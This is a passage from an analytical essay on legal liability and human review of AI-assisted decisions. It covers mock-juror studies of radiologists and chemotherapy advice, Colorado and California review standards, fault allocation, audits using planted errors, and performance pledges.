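A hospital that adopted the double reading could therefore reduce its doctors' legal risk without being sure of catching more bleeds. The double reading caught none in the vignette. It may well help in practice, because people defer more to advice they see before forming their own view, but showing this would require evidence about patients, not jurors.

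### Accepting or rejecting a recommended treatment

Bernstein's mock jurors always knew that the doctor had been wrong about the scan. In many malpractice cases, it is less obvious what the doctor should have done. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested a case of this kind, in which a woman was harmed by her dose of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose.

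Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| AI advice and doctor's response | American public | German public | German physicians |
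|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In all three groups, doctors who rejected standard advice got the lowest ratings, partly because they had also departed from normal practice. The gap of about 0.7 points among Americans and German physicians therefore isn't purely a penalty for rejecting a machine's advice. When the machine recommended an unusual dose, doctors who rejected the advice gave the standard treatment, which malpractice law has traditionally favoured. But Tacconelli and colleagues found their ratings statistically equivalent, in every group, to those of doctors who followed the advice.

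The differences are modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so most participants found even the least popular decision fairly reasonable. All these experiments used short written cases, with no opposing lawyers or deliberation. More importantly for comparative fault, participants judged only the doctor and could not assign a share of the blame to the developer. A jury with that option might treat the doctor more leniently, as the Tesla jury arguably treated McGee.

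### How blame affects reviewers

Radiologists who expect jurors to behave like this have a reason to defer. Suppose one sees no bleed and has to decide whether to order another scan. Let p be the chance that there is a bleed, v the chance that a jury would side with the patient if she missed it, L what losing would cost her, and c the trouble of ordering the scan. Looking only at her own interests, she orders it when:

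p × v × L > c, or p > c ÷ (v × L)

If a correct AI flag raises v from 56 to 75 percent, the threshold falls by a quarter, so a radiologist who would have ordered another scan at a 2 percent chance of a bleed now orders one at 1.5 percent. The flag is also evidence of a bleed, so she should give it some weight anyway. But the legal penalty leads her to order more scans than the evidence alone would. Bernstein's co-author Grayson Baird points out in Penn State's account that patients then face anxiety, extra tests and cost.

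*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists, only two of whom said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. But doctors can distrust an AI flag and still order the scan in case a lawyer asks about it later. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41 percent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

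In hiring and lending, the pressure to defer makes reviewers more likely to refuse, because a mistaken approval is much more likely to be discovered than a wrongful refusal. Jurors rarely get the chance to correct this imbalance.

If reviewers had to pay for every miss, few people would take the job. The invented firm's ten or so careful reviewers still miss 2,000 wrongful refusals a year. At an expected liability of $200 each, that is $400,000, or about $40,000 per reviewer. Those who did take the job could protect themselves by approving all 20,000 applicants whom the system recommends refusing, including the 15,000 it was right about. Judging reviewers by the care they took, rather than by the result, avoids this, but mock jurors' verdicts changed with the machine's answer even when the doctor's conduct stayed the same.

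### Who gains when a jury blames the person

Employers that pay for their staff's negligence seldom recover the money from the employee. The case of the patient who lost $3 million shows how much this matters. Suppose a second jury blames the radiologist more heavily, putting 85 percent on her, 5 percent on the hospital and 10 percent on the developer. Amounts are in millions of dollars and assume several liability.

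| Radiologist's status | Fault on radiologist | She or her insurer pays | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 60% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Independent | 85% | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.45 |
| Hospital employee | 60% | 0 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| Hospital employee | 85% | 0 | 2.70 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

When the radiologist is independent, the harsher verdict saves the two companies $750,000 in total, and the patient loses that amount because the blame has shifted to someone who cannot pay any more. When she is an employee, the developer still saves $600,000, but the hospital pays it instead and the patient loses nothing. Joint and several liability would protect the patient in both cases, provided that at least one company could pay.

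A human reviewer therefore shields some firms but not others. The developer gains in every version, which helps explain why vendors stress that their customers make the final decision. Most employers that use AI to screen applicants are in the hospital's second position, because their reviewers are on the payroll. Blaming the reviewer does not reduce what such an employer owes, and it can leave the employer worse off than if the jury had blamed the software, unless its contract makes the vendor reimburse it.

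This helps oversight, because an employer that pays for its reviewers' mistakes has a reason to give them more time. But it also weakens the developer's reason to fix the errors that reviewers keep missing. A developer whose share falls from 30 to 10 percent gains only a third as much from preventing each injury.

Employers can still benefit from blaming a member of staff instead of management. Many states allow punitive damages against an employer only if managers took part in the misconduct, approved it or were seriously at fault themselves. If a hospital persuades a jury that the fault lay with a careless radiologist rather than with managers who set an impossible pace, it may pay the same compensation but avoid punitive damages. An employer can also benefit when criminal charges fall on a member of staff, as Uber did. The employer can cover a reviewer's damages, but she has to serve any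 probation herself.

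## Legal standards for meaningful review

The blame a reviewer deserves for a wrong refusal, and the legal credit her employer deserves for having her there, depend on what the law expected her to do. Colorado, California and Europe's data protection regulators have each described a proper review, but for different purposes. In Colorado, a refused applicant can ask for a proper review after the decision. Under California's privacy rules, a proper review takes the firm's system out of scope. Under SB 947, California's law on discipline and dismissal, an employer that relies primarily on a system must have a person corroborate the decision. The European regulators use their description to tell whether a decision was solely automated.

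### What a reviewer must have and do

| | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy rules | California SB 947 | European guidelines (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To approve, modify or override | To make or change the decision | Not stated, but the employer cannot use an output she finds wrong | To change the decision |
| Training | In conducting the review | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Not stated | Must be competent |
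| Evidence | Relevant, available primary evidence | The output and other relevant information | The data behind the output, or other supporting information | All the relevant data |
| Understanding of the output | Its intended use, limits, types of input and main factors | Enough to interpret it | Not stated | Not stated separately |
| Independence | Does not default to the output | Analyses the output | Corroborates the decision | More than a token gesture |

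The Colorado General Assembly wrote the most detailed definition of meaningful review. It requires, among other things, that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". A sensible reading is that she would have disagreed if the output had been wrong. She doesn't have to disagree often, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system will nearly always agree with it. No single file can prove that she meets the requirement, because it depends on what she would have done in cases she did not face.

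The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence". In Mikhail Arroyo's case, that would have been the court record. The on-site manager could see only the words "Record(s) Found", so a landlord might argue that the record was not available. If a court agreed, a firm could lighten its reviewers' duties by buying a product that hides the underlying documents. The European guidelines refer to all the relevant data, which may be more than anyone can read. When businesses in California raised this worry, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that a reviewer need not analyse "all" information. That is reasonable for a 300-page file, but it lets the firm choose which pages the reviewer reads.

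SB 947 requires the least of the reviewer. An earlier version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The enacted text, which the news organisation CalMatters reproduces on its Digital Democracy site, only requires the employer to "direct a human to corroborate the decision". CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes a manager who will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product and witness interviews, but the statute lists these only as things the manager may use. The law firm also advises employers to train reviewers and document each review, which is good advice, though the statute doesn't expressly require either. SB 947 is stronger than the other rules in one respect, because the employer cannot use an output that the reviewer has found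 wrong.

None of the four rules sets a minimum time or a maximum caseload. Some commenters on California's privacy rules asked for reasonable limits on the number of tasks a reviewer has to complete and for a description of the system's logic from its developer, but the agency added neither.

Silva Urdaneta's test for civil liability, as described in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, requires the reviewer to have the information that matters to the case, a working understanding of the system, a genuine chance to disagree with it, and the power to change the result. The reviewer must also have used that control. A genuine chance to disagree takes more than formal authority. UnitedHealth's coordinators may have been allowed to depart from nH Predict's estimates, but if they faced discipline for doing so, as the plaintiffs allege, they had little real chance to disagree.

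Silva Urdaneta treats traceability, the ability to reconstruct what happened, as evidence of control and not as a form of it. The distinction is useful because a firm can keep flawless logs of approvals that took ten seconds each. The four conditions give less guidance on how good a review must be, since the invented firm's careful reviewers could satisfy all of them and still miss 2,000 errors.

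Colorado also limits its right to review by requiring the firm to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The invented firm could probably afford it. If 5 percent of the 19,750 people it refuses after nominal review asked for another review, and each took 50 minutes, the cost would be about $49,000 a year, against $1 million for careful review of every file. An employer that has already filled the job may have little to offer on reconsideration, and the statute sets no deadline for finishing a review. The statute also exempts hospitals and health insurers from these duties for most decisions that aren't about their own staff.

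### What an outsider can verify

An inspector can check a reviewer's authority in a job description and their training in attendance records. A short test would show whether the reviewer understands the output. Independent analysis is much harder to verify because it happens in the reviewer's head. On the EU's AI Act, Bauer similarly argues that outsiders can see that a firm assigned and trained someone, but that this is poor evidence that the person can override the system.

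Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. All three parts of the California agency's test describe the reviewer and her work, and none concerns how many errors she catches, although the agency calls the test "performance-based". An auditor could use several kinds of evidence to assess results, but a firm can game every one of them.

| Evidence | What it can show | How a firm could game it |
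|---|---|---|
| Time per case | That nobody could have read the file | Reviewers leave files open while doing something else |
| Caseload | Average time per file, from payroll and decision counts | The firm counts staff who spend most of their hours on other work |
| Override rate by type of case | Whether reviewers step in more where the system is weak | The firm lets the system recommend absurd refusals for reviewers to rescue |
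| Log of documents opened | Whether the reviewer had the primary evidence in front of her | Reviewers click through, or the software opens everything |
| Blind second review | What someone would have decided without the output | The firm picks second reviewers who share the system's habits |
| Planted errors | The share of errors that reviewers catch | The firm plants obvious errors or warns the reviewers |

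Time and caseload are most useful as evidence against a firm. If a firm pays for 280 hours of review and issues 100,000 decisions, its reviewers spend an average of about ten seconds on each, whatever times the software records. But spending ten minutes per file proves only that reviewers had the chance to read the file.

Override rates are more informative when an auditor compares them across types of case. Suppose a screening system attaches the wrong criminal record to 10 percent of applicants with common names and 1 percent of everyone else. Reviewers who check the records should override it about ten times as often for applicants with common names. If they override 2 percent of recommendations in both groups, they are probably not checking the records.

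Blind second reviews can also give a court better evidence on the but-for question than the original reviewer's word. Suppose experts identify 200 wrongful refusals at the invented firm, and other reviewers decide the same files without seeing the recommendation. If unaided reviewers make 30 percent of those errors anyway, the second reviewers would refuse about 60 of the applicants. If the share is 60 percent, they would refuse about 120.

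A second AI model used for this may repeat the first model's mistakes, because models tend to share them. Bauer cites research on more than 350 language models which found that, on one task, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

Designating two human reviewers creates a risk that each will leave the responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk in a hiring example when they tried out a template for documenting oversight.

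### An audit with planted errors

Nominal reviewers at the invented firm catch 5 percent of the system's errors, and careful ones catch 60 percent. To find out which kind a particular reviewer is, an auditor could plant errors in her queue and pass her if she catches a set number. If she catches each error independently with probability p, her chance of catching exactly k out of n is:

P(k) = [n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

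With six planted errors and a pass mark of two, a careful reviewer fails only if she catches none or one. If she has a 60 percent chance of catching each error, the chance of failing is 0.4⁶ + 6 × 0.6 × 0.4⁵, or about 4.1 percent. Larger samples reduce the chance of failing a careful reviewer or passing a careless one.

| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance that a 5% reviewer passes | Chance that a 60% reviewer fails |
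|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Thirteen planted errors per reviewer is the smallest number that keeps both chances below 1 percent, so ten reviewers would require 130. If each error took an expert an hour to prepare, the audit would need 130 hours, less than 1 percent of the time careful review takes. The extra files would also be hard to notice among 20,000 recommended refusals.

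Thirteen planted errors are enough only because the catch rates being compared, 5 and 60 percent, are so far apart. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors would pass the test 58 percent of the time, so a pass is good evidence against nominal review but doesn't show that the review is good. To distinguish a 50 percent catch rate from a 60 percent one with a 5 percent risk of error each way, an auditor would need about 270 planted errors.

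The auditor should test each reviewer separately. If six out of ten reviewers caught every planted error and four caught none, the team would average 60 percent, but applicants whose files went to those four would have no protection. The queue also needs some correct recommendations, and the planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones.

A firm that tests itself has the most opportunities to cheat. It can repeat the test until its reviewers pass, or commission it through its lawyers and try to keep a bad result privileged, as Workday may be able to do with some of its bias tests. An outside auditor would be more credible but would need access to the firm's live queue and confidential files.

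Regulators may not have the staff to do this work. Colorado's legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 to implement SB 26-189 in its first year, on the assumption that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 830 hours. That is enough time for six audits of this size if the employee did nothing else. Only the attorney general can enforce the right to a review. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the firm gets 60 days to fix it before facing a lawsuit, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A firm with nominal reviewers might therefore improve them after a warning and pay nothing for the earlier cases.

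Audits also depend on which records firms keep. Colorado requires deployers to keep, for three years, the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. The statute lists system versions, change logs and documentation of mitigation measures as examples, but not review times or the documents a reviewer opened. Bauer notes that the EU's AI Act will require firms to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Carmen Arroyo took eight months to learn which record had counted against her son. If a European applicant took as long, the firm could already have lawfully deleted the logs.

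### Fault and indemnities in Colorado

Good evidence about reviewers would also help courts divide responsibility between companies. When someone sues over discrimination in a decision that a system materially influenced, Colorado's new law has the court assign each deployer and developer a share of the fault. Suppose the damages are $1 million and the court assigns 60 percent of the fault to an employer whose reviewers never opened a file and 40 percent to the developer. The employer owes $600,000 and the developer owes $400,000, unless existing law makes them jointly liable.

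Without a further rule, the developer could use a contract to avoid paying its $400,000. Vendors often have customers sign an indemnity, a promise to cover the vendor's liability. SB 26-189 voids such clauses where they cover damages for a party's own acts or omissions that violate Colorado's discrimination laws. The ban applies in both directions, so a developer keeps a financial reason to fix the errors that reviewers miss, and an employer cannot make the developer pay for the employer's own careless review.

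The ban has gaps. It doesn't protect a customer that uses a system in a way the developer never intended, if the developer supplied the required documentation. Both companies can still buy insurance, which weakens their incentives unless the insurer charges more for poor oversight. The ban also covers only discrimination, so it doesn't affect indemnities for ordinary negligence.

Small deployers have the best case against it. A landlord with 20 apartments cannot test a vendor's model, and the vendor's promise to cover any claim was a simple way to put the risk on the company that could test it. Allocating liability by relative fault should leave most of it with the vendor, but the landlord has to go through a lawsuit to find out. Relative fault also lets a developer gain from careless customers, as in the radiologist example.

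### Changing what the firm must prove or pay

SB 947 and Colorado's presumption already make firms produce some evidence about their reviewers. A legislature could go further and treat every review as nominal until the firm proves otherwise, perhaps with an audit that plants errors to see whether reviewers catch them. This would put the burden of proof on the party that has the records.

It also favours firms that keep good records. A manager who knows her ten employees well may review a dismissal conscientiously but have no log of the review. Governor Newsom had a related concern when he vetoed SB 947's predecessor in 2025. HR Dive reported that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", which applied even to businesses using innocuous tools.

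The effectiveness of a burden of proof depends on the penalty for failing to meet it. SB 947's civil penalty is $500 per violation. At $1 a minute, ten minutes of review costs $10, which is less than the expected penalty for skipping it if the chance of getting caught is above about 2 percent. An investigation with witness interviews might take ten hours and cost $600, which is more than the penalty even if detection were certain. Other remedies, such as reinstatement, may therefore do more to persuade employers to investigate.

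Another option is to make firms liable for wrongful refusals whether or not a person signed off on them. In the cost model, this removed the reward for nominal review but did not always make careful review worth paying for. Its main advantage is that firms can choose the cheapest way to prevent errors, which may be cleaner data rather than more reviewers. But a court would have to determine which refusals were wrongful. It can tell that a lender misread someone's income, but not which of 200 qualified applicants should have got a job. A lender liable only for wrongful refusals might also approve loans that borrowers cannot repay.

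Claimants could instead argue that foreseeable deference is a design defect. American product liability law generally treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Here, the alternative might be a screen that shows the file first and the recommendation only after the reviewer has recorded a view. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case made a similar argument when they said the car should have checked whether its driver was paying attention.

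This approach is attractive because a developer can redesign the screen for every customer at once. However, the deployer sets the caseload, and a reviewer who has ten seconds per file cannot read it, however well the screen is designed. Reviewers may also defer more as a system makes fewer errors, so courts would need to avoid punishing a developer for improving its product. And a claimant who has lost only a job or a loan usually cannot use product liability law.

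### Pledges to pay when oversight fails

Bauer explores a contractual solution in which a company that sells AI-assisted expert work promises to pay its client if the work turns out to be wrong. A seller with capable reviewers would expect to pay rarely, while one with nominal reviewers would expect to pay often and might not dare to make the promise. Clients could therefore use a large enough pledge to judge whether the reviewers are capable, which they cannot learn by inspecting the work.

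To compensate the client fully on average, the pledge must be at least the value of the work divided by the probability that the client can prove a failure. For work worth $100,000 and an 85 percent chance of proof, that is about $118,000. The chance of proof falls if the person checking the work uses the same AI model as the person who produced it, because the two share blind spots. At 51 percent, the pledge must be about $196,000. The seller must also have that much money, and a court must be willing to enforce the pledge.

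In Bauer's model, American courts limit agreed damages to compensation for the actual loss, so they will not enforce a pledge to pay more. English courts can enforce a larger pledge if it protects a legitimate interest, and Bauer assumes that they might treat real human oversight as such an interest. But they would do so only where pledges separate good sellers from bad ones, which requires courts to enforce large pledges. Low expectations of enforcement can therefore sustain themselves. In the main English calibration, if people expect courts to enforce less than about 1.77 times the loss, that expectation falls to compensation alone, and pledges no longer separate good sellers from bad ones. A temporary loss of insurance could start that decline, and restoring the insurance might not reverse it.

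A computer has checked the core logic of the model, but this shows only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Bauer acknowledges that no decided case supports the main assumption about courts. Bauer calibrated the numbers to legal sources and earlier work rather than estimating them from data, and other calibrations put the 1.77 threshold between about 1.6 and 2.2. Bauer also discloses founding and running a compliance advisory firm and publishing a practitioner's book based on this research. The firm could profit if companies sought advice on such pledges, which is a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

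The proposal has a more basic limitation for joint decisions, because the pledge protects the client. A bank could obtain a pledge from its software vendor, but the people it refuses have no contract with the vendor and would receive nothing. In Colorado, a pledge covering a deployer's own liability for discrimination might also be void.

### Evidence before deployment

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot perform the oversight functions that the policies give them. The policies also lend legitimacy to flawed tools, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge. The Loomis ruling fits this description fairly well, since the Wisconsin court limited how judges may use COMPAS scores but still allowed their use. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm,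 an agency should justify using one at all, present evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and win public approval.

Gathering this evidence could take a long time, and the existing process may be worse than using the system. Suppose the invented firm's staff would wrongly refuse 8,000 people a year without the system, compared with 4,750 with the system and nominal review. If gathering evidence delayed the system by a year, the firm would wrongly refuse 3,250 more people. A trial with a few reviewers would reduce the delay, and planted errors could supply much of the evidence. The results would go out of date when the developer changed the model. However, Colorado requires developers to notify deployers of material updates, and a deployer could repeat the audit then. Green's proposal is harder to apply to private firms, which have no obvious equivalent of public approval.

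A trial also needs a definition of success. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers should specify what role they want the person to play and write the rules to suit it. That role might be to correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons, slow the process down or protect the dignity of the people affected. A trial that uses planted errors tests only whether the person corrects mistakes.

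Specifying the reviewers' role matters most for tasks where review lowers accuracy. At Firm C in the earlier comparison of override rates, the system alone would have made 200 wrong decisions out of 10,000, and reviewers raised the number to 1,000. If their role is to correct errors, a law that requires them to review every file harms 800 people for no benefit, and the firm should spend the money on better data or on appeals. Reviewers may still be worth having if their role is to listen to applicants, but the firm should not cite their presence as evidence that its decisions are accurate.

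Lawmakers would have to work out these roles for each kind of decision, and the roles can conflict. A hospital may want a radiologist to catch the software's errors, keep the queue moving and take responsibility for the result. If a statute listed all three roles, she would still have to decide which to give up when 200 scans are waiting.
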